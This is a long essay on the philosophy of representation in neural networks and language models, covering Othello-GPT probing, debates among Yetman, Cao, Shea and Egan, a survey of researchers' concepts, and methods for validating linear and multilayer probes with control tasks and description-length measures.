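Yetman uses a map of Toronto to show how the other conditions limit what counts as a representation. If he could use the map only to soak up spilled milk, the information on it wouldn't be exploitable. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but nothing Yetman does with it relates to ink, so it doesn't represent the printer's ink stock.

Yetman takes the main rival explanation to be that a language model works like a giant look-up table, which pairs each input with a stored output. Such a table should fail on truly new inputs, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give you 13 × 12. He describes two experiments in which models succeed on truly new inputs.

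In the first, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The moves it predicted were legal 99.99% of the time. When they retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game tree and tested it on games from the whole tree, its moves were still legal 99.98% of the time.

In the second, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a language model sixty examples that paired colour codes with colour names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairings were random. The model might have memorised the codes in training, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the colour space, which made every pairing unfamiliar but kept the relations between colours. Accuracy after the rotation was 36%.

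A critic could say that the model uses approximate look-up instead. A translation program might store "kitten" with the French *chaton* and, when first given "kitty", output *chaton* again because the two words share several pairs of letters. Yetman replies that this is still a kind of representational explanation, because the program would be comparing the input with stored representations of letter patterns. The reply makes his conclusion easier to defend but weaker, because it also counts a model that matches surface features as representational.

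Yetman doesn't think behaviour can settle the matter. If a driver arrives at her children's school from an unfamiliar starting point, she may have used a map, tried every road, or happened to make only right turns in a city where this works. To find out which, one has to examine the internal process that guided her. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read from Othello-GPT whether each square held the player's own piece, the opponent's piece or nothing. They then changed the activations to flip one square from "yours" to "mine", and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Yetman takes the probe result to satisfy his first two conditions and the intervention to satisfy the others.

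Yetman's inference from the probe result deserves some suspicion. He reasons that if a small linear probe can extract the information, a much more complex network can exploit it, just as an adult can follow any clue that a child can. Ritchie and colleagues reject a similar step in the decoder's dictum. The inference is reasonable if "can exploit" means that the network could learn to use the information, but doubtful if it means that the network can use it with its present weights. Yetman's overall argument still holds, because the intervention on Othello-GPT shows that altering the state changes the moves.

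Yetman also leaves out Shea and Harding's requirement that a representation be capable of misrepresenting. They impose it because they think misrepresentation should explain failure. He objects that how well a system does depends on its algorithm as well as its representations. Someone who consistently holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost. And if a map shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else wrongly, a driver who stays on the highways will do as well as one with a perfect map.

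These examples show that accuracy alone doesn't explain success. But Shea can reply that content explains success together with the algorithm that uses it, and that the highway driver succeeds because the part of the map she relies on is correct. If we drop the condition, we also need another account of when a state is in error to tell whether the toy network's state misrepresents "sheep" as singular or correctly represents that the word has no final -s. Yetman acknowledges that he hasn't explained what determines a representation's content. His conditions are therefore better suited to showing that a model has representations than to determining what they represent.

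### Has anyone observed a representation?

Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, introduces representations as entities that cognitive scientists postulate to explain how a system performs a task. Some realists think neuroscience has gone beyond postulating them. Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural representations observed*, argue that experimenters routinely observe and manipulate neural representations, and that these are therefore as real as neurons. They cite retinal cells that fire for particular features of a scene and prefrontal cells that keep firing after a stimulus has gone.

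Nanay (2022), in *Entity realism about mental representations*, bases his realism on manipulation alone. He borrows from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who became convinced that electrons exist because physicists could spray them onto a niobium ball to change its charge. Hacking thought this kind of control justifies belief in an entity even if one doubts the theories about it. Nanay applies the idea to motor representations, which guide actions such as reaching for and gripping an object.

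Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, replies to both arguments. An electrode may let a scientist observe that a neuron fires, but she infers the representation from what she observes. Thomson and Piccinini's own criteria for a representation include carrying information about something outside the system and guiding behaviour, and she can't observe that a signal meets them without a theory of what representations are.

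Drayson objects that the experimenters Nanay cites changed the size or position of objects and measured how people's movements changed. They manipulated the environment and inferred that motor representations had changed too. Thomson and Piccinini have better cases, in which experimenters manipulated the neurons themselves, such as by electrically stimulating motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys. But a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the neurons represent anything, since calling them representations attributes content to them, which requires a theory. Counting two separate neural events as instances of the same representation also requires a theory.

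Scientific realists believe in whatever their best-supported theories postulate, observable or not. Drayson doesn't deny that representations exist, but she thinks the case for them has to be made in this way. Her argument concerns living brains, but it carries over to language models. Even with full access to a model's activations, we would still need a theory, because the numbers alone don't show what, if anything, they represent.

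### Evidence and nature

Realists object to Cao that how we detect something is different from what makes it what it is. A doctor may use a test to detect an infection, but the doctor's ability to get a positive result isn't what makes the patient infected. Similarly, probes and interventions may be the best evidence that a state represents number without being any part of what makes it represent number.

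Cao requires only that we *can* identify the state, so realists need a stronger counterexample than a network that nobody has probed. A harder case for her is a network that encodes the subject's number in a format so convoluted that no probe people could build would find it. The state would explain the network's choice of verb forms as well as a simpler one would, so a realist would call it a representation, while Cao's conditions seem to exclude it. If someone then invented a better probe, the state would apparently become a representation without any change in the network. Cao could avoid this by counting every probe that is possible in principle, but then it's unclear what the reference to *our* abilities adds.

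A pragmatist can reply that her view is less permissive than it sounds, because a candidate fails if the network doesn't respond as the researcher predicted. This test ruled out the group that put one boy together with several keys. To that extent, the network's own workings constrain the pragmatist as much as the realist.

Realists also have to make some choices. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT, when judging whether one sentence follows from another, often relied on whether the second reused words from the first. This works on common datasets but fails on one designed to defeat it. Whether BERT's behaviour is robust, and so whether Yetman's third condition holds, therefore depends on which datasets one considers. Yetman accepts this, writing that "different questions demand different answers", which sounds a lot like Cao's pluralism. He also cites Cao in support of the requirement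 that changing a representation should change behaviour in ways that make sense given its content. Frances Egan has objected that Shea's account, too, contains a pragmatic element that he didn't recognise, and Shea has published a reply.

The two sides disagree less in practice than in their slogans. Neither accepts a high probe score as proof, and Cao and Yetman would both want to change the state and see whether the output changes to match. They still disagree about representations that nobody could ever detect, and Shea's appeal to history adds another disagreement. A trained network and its accidental duplicate would respond identically to every probe and every intervention, so either both meet Cao's conditions or neither does. For Shea, only the trained one represents anything. Realists can object that Cao makes representation depend on facts about investigators, but Shea makes it depend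 on facts about the past, and neither kind of fact makes any difference to what the network does now.

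## Deflationary and sceptical views: content as a gloss, the concept as confused

Shea and Cao each give conditions for a state to represent something. Frances Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers University, agrees that the states are real but thinks facts about the system never fully settle what they represent. She calls her view deflationary. *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi 2026), a review of her book, describes her position as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism, the view that talk of representation is a useful pretence.

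### Theory and gloss

In her *Brains Blog* precis, Egan reduces her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, to three claims. The first is that calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about. The second is that content isn't essential to a state, since the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. The third is that people always attribute content for some practical purpose.

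On Egan's account, a scientist explains an ability by working out which mathematical function the system computes, which algorithm it uses, and which physical states carry out the steps. The explanation also needs some facts about the environment. For example, one mechanism in early vision takes the light intensity at each point of an image and computes how quickly the intensity changes across it. In our surroundings, rapid changes tend to occur at the edges of objects. These facts explain how we detect edges without mentioning a representation of an edge. Egan does say that the inputs and outputs represent numbers, but only because this follows from describing the mechanism as computing a function. She sees little point in asking whether they *really* represent numbers.

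When scientists go on to say that the output represents an edge, they add what Egan calls a gloss, an informal description that suits their purposes. The gloss connects the computation to the ability they set out to explain, which people describe as seeing edges. It also lets them count some runs of the mechanism as accurate and others as mistakes.

Egan writes about brains, but one can apply her distinction between theory and gloss to Nanda and colleagues' probing experiment, in which flipping a square from "yours" to "mine" in Othello-GPT's activations changed the moves it predicted. Egan could accept nearly all of this as theory, including the activation vectors, the probe's weighted sum, its correlation with the state of the square and the effects of the edit. She would call it a gloss to say that the network represents the square as "mine".

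Another gloss would fit equally well. Othello-GPT received only moves, never a board. Apart from the four discs that start on the board, every disc has the colour of whoever last placed or flipped it. Someone interested in how the network plays could say that the state means "this square is mine", while someone interested in how it processes lists could say that it means "the player to move was the last to place or flip a disc here". Both glosses are true in the same positions, and the edit has the same effect whichever one we choose. A realist like Shea would choose the content that best explains the network's success, but here both seem to explain it equally well.

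Egan treats the frog in the same way. Its internal state means "fly" to someone studying the frog's place in its environment, "food" to someone studying how it survives, and "small dark moving thing" to someone studying the prey-catching mechanism. A reader of the precis objected that "prey-catching" is already an interpretation, so the investigator's purposes affect the theory as well as the gloss. Egan replied that scientists describe the ability in such terms at the outset, but that doesn't mean their explanation of it has to use them.

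### Finding vehicles without content

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, make a related objection. An experimenter looking for vehicles in a brain starts with a variable that she takes to be the content, such as the onset of a cue, and searches for signals that correlate with it. She then revises her ideas about the vehicle, the content and the computation together. She may switch from a neuron's firing rate to the timing of its spikes, or from one cell to a population. If she needs content to find the vehicle, they argue, Egan can't put content outside the theory and still treat the vehicle as real. They suspect that Egan's view will collapse, either into pragmatism about both vehicles and content, as in Cao, or into full realism.

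In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan says that they confuse content with the facts that help determine it. She includes the correlation between a cell and a stimulus in the theory, but not the step from that correlation to a content, because this step also depends on what the scientist wants to explain. She grants that a provisional content can help someone discover a vehicle. A scientist might guess that certain cells represent edges, use the guess to find out exactly what they respond to, and then revise it. But this doesn't make content an essential property of the cells.

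That seems a good answer to an argument about discovery. Mace's *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* makes an argument that is harder to answer and applies to any realist about vehicles, including Shea. To show that a pattern of activity isn't an artefact of one instrument, researchers have to find the same pattern again at other times, with other tools and in other brains, so they need a standard for what counts as the same pattern. Suppose they make active neurons glow with a fluorescent protein. The vehicle might be the arrangement of the glowing cells, the connections between them, or their connections to cells further on. Researchers can't require an exact match, because connections differ between brains and change from moment to moment.

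In practice, researchers average or smooth away differences until the patterns match. Mace thinks this is reasonable science. But smoothing may lump together several different vehicles or discard details that matter to the brain. A match between smoothed patterns therefore doesn't establish that either pattern is a real vehicle.

### Does the argument work for artificial networks?

In a later post, Mace separates two problems. One is choosing between rival candidates for the vehicle, which is much easier in an artificial network, where researchers can change one thing at a time. The other is that it's unclear where a vehicle begins and ends, even when researchers can see every activation.

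In the toy network, at least, one can draw the boundaries without mentioning content. Two activation vectors belong in the same group if the later layers do the same thing with both. Those layers favour a plural verb whenever h₁ − h₂ is above zero, so the vectors fall into two groups. Anyone who knew the weights could find these groups without a probe or any knowledge of grammar, as Egan's view requires.

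In a real language model, the same rule would put nearly every vector in its own group, because the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary and almost any change to a vector slightly shifts some of these probabilities. To get useful groups, the researcher has to ignore some differences in the output. Suppose the toy network also wrote "growls" instead of "barks" whenever h₁ + h₂ was below 5. The vectors (2, 4) and (1, 3) both have a difference of −2, but their sums are 6 and 4. A researcher studying singular and plural verbs would group them together, while one studying the choice of verb would separate them.

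Comparing networks requires ignoring even more detail. According to Mace, Shea proposed in 2007 that vehicle types should be ones that different networks trained on the same task can share. The direction (1, −1) is too specific to be such a type, because a second network could perform the same task using a different direction.

Mace and Roskies are therefore half right about artificial networks. The researcher has to choose which outputs to explain, but she can do so without assigning a content. Once she has also decided how small a difference to ignore, the weights determine the groups. Egan can say that both groupings are real and that the researcher picks one, which is very close to Cao's pragmatism about vehicles. The argument gives Egan no reason to adopt realism about content.

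### Asking the researchers

Egan thinks scientists can keep talking about representations, as long as nobody mistakes the gloss for theory. A sceptic may doubt that they share a usable concept of representation at all. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested this by asking researchers to apply the word rather than define it. They advertised online and sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and 736 people completed the survey. They excluded some of these, such as people who couldn't say what the survey had been about, and their statistics imply that about 520 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers remained.

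Each participant read about four invented experiments in which part of the brain, such as the fusiform face area, responded to pictures. They rated six descriptions of how the activity related to the stimulus on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Three descriptions used the terms *represents*, *is about* and *identifies*, and the other three used *responds to*, *processes* and *carries information about*.

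On average, neuroscientists and psychologists accepted the last three descriptions and neither agreed nor disagreed with the first three. Answers to the first three clustered in the middle rather than splitting between agreement and disagreement. Yet when Favela and Machery asked whether cognition involves representations, an overwhelming majority said yes.

Favela and Machery also varied the details of the experiments:

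- It made little difference whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole area.
- Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" if the area responded only to faces than if it also responded to houses. For neuroscientists, the difference wasn't statistically significant.
- Placing the area within a larger network, which gave it a function, had no detectable effect on whether people said "represents".
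- When a face area responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it misrepresented the house.

The finding about function is awkward for Cao and the realists, because both think a state's role in the system matters a great deal. But the participants learned only that the area belonged to a network. They didn't read about an intervention with the predicted effect, which is the evidence Cao asks for.

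In "Investigating the Concept of Representation", Favela and Machery say only that the concept seems imprecise, and stay neutral on whether to reform it or drop it. In their *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, they call it "unclear" because researchers don't know when to apply it, and "confused" because researchers who won't speak of misrepresentation are treating representations like natural signs. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. Favela and Machery doubt that reform or elimination would succeed, and suggest that scientists might have to live with an imprecise concept, as they have with "gene".

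The evidence for confusion is weaker than the evidence for unclarity. One reader suggested that scientists might want to know more about a brain area before calling its response a mistake, and Favela and Machery conceded that their data can't rule this out. They also conceded that their sample's lack of AI researchers is a limitation. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the concept of representation used in AI differs fundamentally from the one in cognitive science, including in how it treats misrepresentation. If so, we can learn little from the survey about what people mean when they write that BERT represents grammatical number.

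### What the concept does for science

In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa accept that "representation" is ambiguous but don't think this is a defect. Neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as light, which is why people see flashes when they press on their eyes. Scientists say these neurons represent light because light is what matters for explaining vision. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue that in most of neuroscience nobody knows yet what a good explanation will look like, so a precise definition would be premature. This is a reasonable defence of ambiguity in an unfinished science, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a probe result justifies the word.

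In his *Commentary* (2023), Andrew Richmond objects to how Favela and Machery interpret their survey results. He points out that participants had to sort brain activity into representations and everything else. Their answers suggest that the concept doesn't work well for sorting, but that would be a reason to reform or drop it only if its usefulness depended on sorting. Engineers use fluid mechanics to model traffic without believing that traffic is a fluid, and a survey asking them whether it is one would not show whether the model is useful. Richmond would rather test what people can predict after describing something as a representation. He adds that the participants may have been cautious because they knew that philosophers were asking.

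Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, extends this to the philosophical debate. Philosophers see that scientists explain things with representations, assume that they do so by attributing a special property to the brain, and then argue about what that property is. Richmond thinks they should first ask what the notion of representation allows scientists to do. He answers that it lets them use the structure of one domain as a model of another. For example, if you found an unfamiliar computer on a beach, you would probably think of its electrical states as 1s and 0s, because logic would help you work out what causes what inside it.

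In the same way, calling an activation "mine" lets a researcher use the rules of Othello to predict how an edit will change the network's moves. The description is successful if those predictions are accurate. Richmond calls his approach methodological nominalism. He thinks representational explanations can be true, and he doesn't deny that there is a property of being a representation, but he doesn't think we need to define that property to understand why the explanations work. He notes that Cao, by contrast, still gives conditions for something to "count as" a representation, which exposes her to objections that he avoids.

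On Richmond's account, the rules of Othello can predict the network's moves so well only because the network's causal structure roughly mirrors the game's. Realists can reply that this mirroring, which the network exploits, is what they have always meant by representation. Richmond's approach makes defining representation less urgent, but it doesn't show that realists are wrong.

A sceptic can also accept the causal structure and ask what the word "representation" adds. Sprevak and Fallon report that John Krakauer and William Ramsey hold roughly this view about neuroscience. They argue that "causal mediator" explanations, which don't mention representation, can explain and predict just as well, so the standard of evidence for representations should be higher. The sceptic in the table takes this position. The table's last column is an inference from each side's arguments.

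| View | Is the vehicle independent of the probe? | Is the content? | What would change their mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao | The activity is, but its grouping into vehicles isn't | No, it depends partly on the role the researcher has in mind | A case where science needs a fact about representation that no probe or intervention could reveal |
| Realist | Yes | Yes, the system's own use determines it | Cases where use leaves the content open until an investigator chooses |
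| Egan | Yes | The correlations behind it are, but the choice of content depends on the investigator's purposes | An ability that no causal theory could explain without mentioning content |
| Sceptic | The causal states are, but calling them vehicles adds nothing | There may be no content to ask about | A successful prediction that depends on content and that a purely causal account can't match |

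## Does the probe find the property or learn it?

Researchers often train probes on many thousands of labelled examples, which may be enough for a probe to learn to compute the property instead of finding it in the network.

### Probes on untrained networks

One way to check whether a probe finds a property or learns it is to probe an untrained network. Zhang and Bowman did this in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a list of numbers as it goes. They left one LSTM with random weights and trained another as a language model on 63 million sentences. Then they trained probes with a hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict each word's part of speech, using 45 tags such as "singular noun" and "past-tense verb".

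The table gives the accuracy of the probes on each network's first layer. The last column shows the accuracy of always choosing each word's most common tag in the probe's training data.

| Share of the probe's training data | Untrained network | Language model | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.7% | 96.7% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 81.8% |

With all the data, the untrained network came within three points of the language model. It also beat the 91.8% scored by an LSTM trained on 63 million sentences to reproduce its input. On a harder task with 1,327 finer grammatical labels, the untrained network scored 85.4%, while choosing each word's most frequent label gave 71.6%. The probe must also have used information from the surrounding words.

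A probe can do well on an untrained network because random weights still produce different vectors for different words, and for the same word with different neighbours. Engineers had long exploited this in "reservoir computing", where they train only a classifier on top of a fixed random network. Zhang and Bowman suspected that their probe was memorising combinations of neighbouring words along with their tags. Memorising would take many examples, which fits the steep fall in performance on the untrained network when the probe had only 1% of the data.

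Zhang and Bowman also trained probes to identify neighbouring words, and the untrained network beat every trained one. The trained language models preserved less information about nearby words but still gave better tags, so Zhang and Bowman concluded that these models had learned real grammatical features. The three-point gap therefore understates the difference between the trained and untrained networks.

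A trained network may use distinctions it had before training. Even random word vectors distinguish "dog" from "dogs", and a trained network could keep that distinction and rely on it to choose singular or plural verbs. Subtracting an untrained baseline would then hide a property that the network uses, because the subtraction credits the probe only with what training added.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, keep the trained network and change the labels instead. Their network was ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers of LSTMs. For parts of speech, the procedure is:

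1. List every word type in the corpus. "Dog" is one type, however many times it occurs, and each occurrence is a token.
2. Give each type a random tag, drawing tags in the proportions in which they occur in the real data. "Dog" might become a preposition.
3. Label every token with its type's random tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on new sentences.

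The random tag is unrelated to dogs or the grammar of "dog", so the probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Memorising also works on new sentences, because most of their words occurred in training. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with a multilayer probe that had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They also tried a linear probe limited to ten weighted sums of the activations and a multilayer probe with only ten hidden units.

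| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, restricted | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes perform almost equally well on real tags. On random tags, the unrestricted multilayer probe is more than 20 points ahead of the linear one, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it lowered the multilayer probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1.

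The two probes also made different mistakes. The multilayer probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, although the correct tag was singular. The linear probe did this much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the multilayer probe detected separate signs in ELMo's representations that the word was plural and that it was a name, then combined them itself.

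Choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that can't memorise words, but such probes may miss information in the representation. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. The closest equivalent of a linear probe got 89.0% accuracy with a selectivity of 6.6, while the multilayer probe got 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7. We can't tell from selectivity alone whether the multilayer probe found information that the simpler one couldn't reach or memorised more.

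Control accuracy depends partly on the probe and partly on how easy it is to recognise a word from its vector. The same kind of linear probe reached 75.7% on random tags with an untrained LSTM, 71.2% with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. Probes had usually done slightly better on parts of speech at ELMo's first layer than at its second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this was because word identity is easier to read from the first layer, not because that layer encodes parts of speech better.

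Others have objected to the design of the control. It gives each word one random tag, so "love" has the same tag in every sentence, whether it is a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for such a task would only memorise tags, so the task is a strange comparison for one that depends on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which uses a language model as the probe, questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, though other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite.

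### How much can a linear probe memorise?

Even a linear probe can memorise a lot if the activation vectors have enough dimensions, although Hewitt and Liang's results made linear probes look like the safe choice.

There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the four training sentences of the toy example, and a straight line can produce 14 of them. For instance, it can separate the sentences about boys, where h₁ + h₂ is 2 or 3, from the sentences about keys, where it is 8. The two labellings it can't produce are those that give "The boy goes to the movies" and "The keys are on the table" one label and the other two sentences the other. Restricting a researcher to linear probes would therefore have excluded only the boy-or-keys group from the arbitrary groupings she might have tried.

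Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the general rule. Suppose N points lie in d dimensions in "general position", which means that they have no special alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane. The number of two-way labellings that a linear probe can produce is

2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For four points in a plane, this is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the same sum as an upper limit for points in any position.

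If N is at most d + 1, the sum contains every nonzero C(N − 1, k). These terms add up to 2^(N − 1), so the probe can produce all 2^N labellings. If N is 2(d + 1), the sum contains the first half of these terms. Since C(n, k) = C(n, n − k), the two halves have equal sums, so the probe can produce half of all labellings.

Each activation vector in the language model Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe can therefore fit every possible labelling of 4,097 such vectors in general position, and half of all labellings of 8,194. The share it can fit drops abruptly around that point, as *McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions* (2016) also notes. Cover's formula implies that the probe fails on fewer than one labelling in 100,000 at 7,800 vectors, and succeeds on fewer than one in 100,000 at 8,600. A researcher with 2,000 sentences would get perfect accuracy on her training data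 even if she had chosen the labels by tossing a coin.

A probe may be able to memorise fewer random labels with real activations, because they often occupy far fewer dimensions than they have entries. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's theorem to such cases. If all the vectors lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, the halfway point would fall from about 8,200 vectors to about 200, which is still a lot of random labels to memorise.

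Testing on held-out data partly answers the worry. A probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss will score about 50% on new sentences. Cover's theorem implies that, with 4,096 or fewer training vectors in general position, for either class there is a linear probe that fits all the training labels and puts the next vector in that class. The training labels alone therefore don't determine the label of a new vector. If the trained probe still does well on new sentences, the network's vectors must be laid out in a way that suits the property and the training method.

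But a probe can also do well on new sentences by memorising words, which is how Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right. Researchers can prevent this by testing the probe only on words that don't occur in the training set. The probe could still rely on correlates of the property, such as the final -s in the toy example.

### Counting the bits

We can evaluate a probe by how much effort it took to reach its final performance, as well as by the performance itself. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn this into a problem about sending messages. Alice has a set of activation vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

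If Alice and Bob had the same trained probe, sending a label to which the probe gave probability p would take −log₂ p bits. A label with a probability of 0.88 would take 0.18 bits, and one with a probability of 0.5 would take 1 bit. But Bob doesn't have a trained probe, so the bits needed to give him one must be counted too.

In the "online code", Alice never sends the probe itself. She and Bob agree in advance on its design, its starting weights and the training method. She sends the first block of labels without using a probe. Both of them train a probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

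L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(yₜᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₍ᵢ₊₁₎ | x), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

Here K is the number of possible labels, S is the number of blocks, and tᵢ is the number of labels Bob has after block i. The probe with weights θᵢ was trained on those tᵢ labels, and p_θᵢ is the probability it assigns to the whole next block of labels y, given their activation vectors x.

In an invented example, two probes are trained on the same 800 sentences, and both reach 95% accuracy on held-out sentences. Probe A learns whether the subject is plural, and probe B learns an arbitrary binary label for each noun.

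| Labels sent | Bits per label, A | Total bits, A | Bits per label, B | Total bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401–800 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.4 | 160 |
| All | | 250 | | 490 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. Probe A found a rule after 100 examples, while probe B had to learn the nouns one by one. Sending the labels with probe B therefore takes nearly twice as many bits as with probe A, even though the two probes are equally accurate.

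Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers. At ELMo's lowest layer, which contains word vectors without any context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the code for the random tags was longer (302 kilobits compared with 173). At the next layer up, the code was 515 kilobits for the random tags and 96 for the real ones. Across ten versions of the probe on the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

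Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment, Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. Accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code grew from 192 kilobits to 294.

They got similar results with a different code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights directly and training removes units that take more bits to send than they save. The probes for real tags kept between 33 and 75 units in each hidden layer, while those for random tags kept between 137 and 481.

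On this approach, a good probe learns the property easily. But what is easy to learn depends on the design and training method that Alice and Bob agreed on, and different properties might be easy for the network's later layers to use. A short code isn't proof that the network learned the property either. With the randomised ELMo, the code was 294 kilobits, well below the 462 for the word vectors alone, presumably because even random layers mix in some context. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues for the most powerful probe available, rather than a simple one, if the aim is to estimate how much information about the property the representation contains.

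### Baselines in 2025 and 2026

These remedies date from 2018 to 2020, when researchers mostly probed LSTMs and early transformers for grammar, and the remedies soon became standard. In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) presented software that generates control tasks automatically. They advise researchers to try probes of many sizes and to be suspicious if selectivity starts to fall as the probes grow.

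Random tags for word types make little sense when the property belongs to a whole sentence, as Belinkov noted, so researchers now design controls around the specific shortcut they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only clue. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

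Many recent papers use a simpler control, shuffling the labels across all the examples. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which probes for the difference between reasoning and memorisation, a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 48.75%. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes on a task with two answers stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored almost 100%. This test is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's because, if the shuffled labels have no pattern that recurs in the test set, even a probe that memorises perfectly will score at chance on it. The control can expose a leak between training and test data, but it can't show that the probe is too weak to memorise words.

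A more useful addition is a classifier given only the text. *Beyond Fixed Directions* trains one on word counts, and *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains one on short sequences of letters. If such a classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the network does more than pass on the text. In the toy example, a classifier given only the letters of each subject noun could have matched the probe on all seven sentences, including its mistake about "sheep". *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, recommends using both random labels and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences as controls.

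Selectivity scores need careful reading. Wang and colleagues followed probes through the training of the Pythia models and found that selectivity for two grammatical properties rose steadily but was negative at every checkpoint. For properties of short word sequences, they let no sequence appear in both the training and test sets. The control probe therefore had nothing useful to memorise and did worse than guessing the average, which made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. In these results, the trend over training is easier to interpret than the absolute numbers.

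The toy probe's direction tracks final -s, but a probe like that could still be highly selective for "plural" if arbitrary labels were hard to memorise. So Barez and colleagues seem to go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probing, and even causal analysis, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper recommends that researchers test each finding against explicit alternative explanations and report how uncertain it is. By that standard, the untrained network and the text-only classifier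 are only two of the many alternatives to test against.

### Is such a probe still picking something out?

A probe that learned the property itself, rather than finding it in the network, can still identify and re-identify a state, as Cao's first condition requires. The multilayer probe that learned Hewitt and Liang's random tags sorted ELMo's activation vectors into 45 groups, and it put vectors from new sentences into the right group 92.8% of the time. The vectors are in the network and have effects there. Each group therefore seems to be a candidate representation relative to that probe, even if it puts "dog" together with "although" and "seventeen".

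The requirement to identify the state again excludes some candidates. A lookup table for seven sentences can't classify an eighth, and a probe trained on coin-toss labels does no better than chance on new sentences. But the requirement doesn't exclude groups that depend on memorised words, because those words recur in new sentences.

So the probe for random tags picks out a set of the network's states, but the network doesn't process those states as a group. Similarly, a probe can reliably find the nouns in the untrained LSTM, but the network hasn't learned to use the difference between nouns and verbs, so we would have no reason to expect that editing a noun's encoding into a verb's would produce a fitting change in the output. Cao can deny that this network represents parts of speech, but only by appealing to her second condition, manipulation. Shea can deny it too, since no training or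 selection has stabilised anything the network does.

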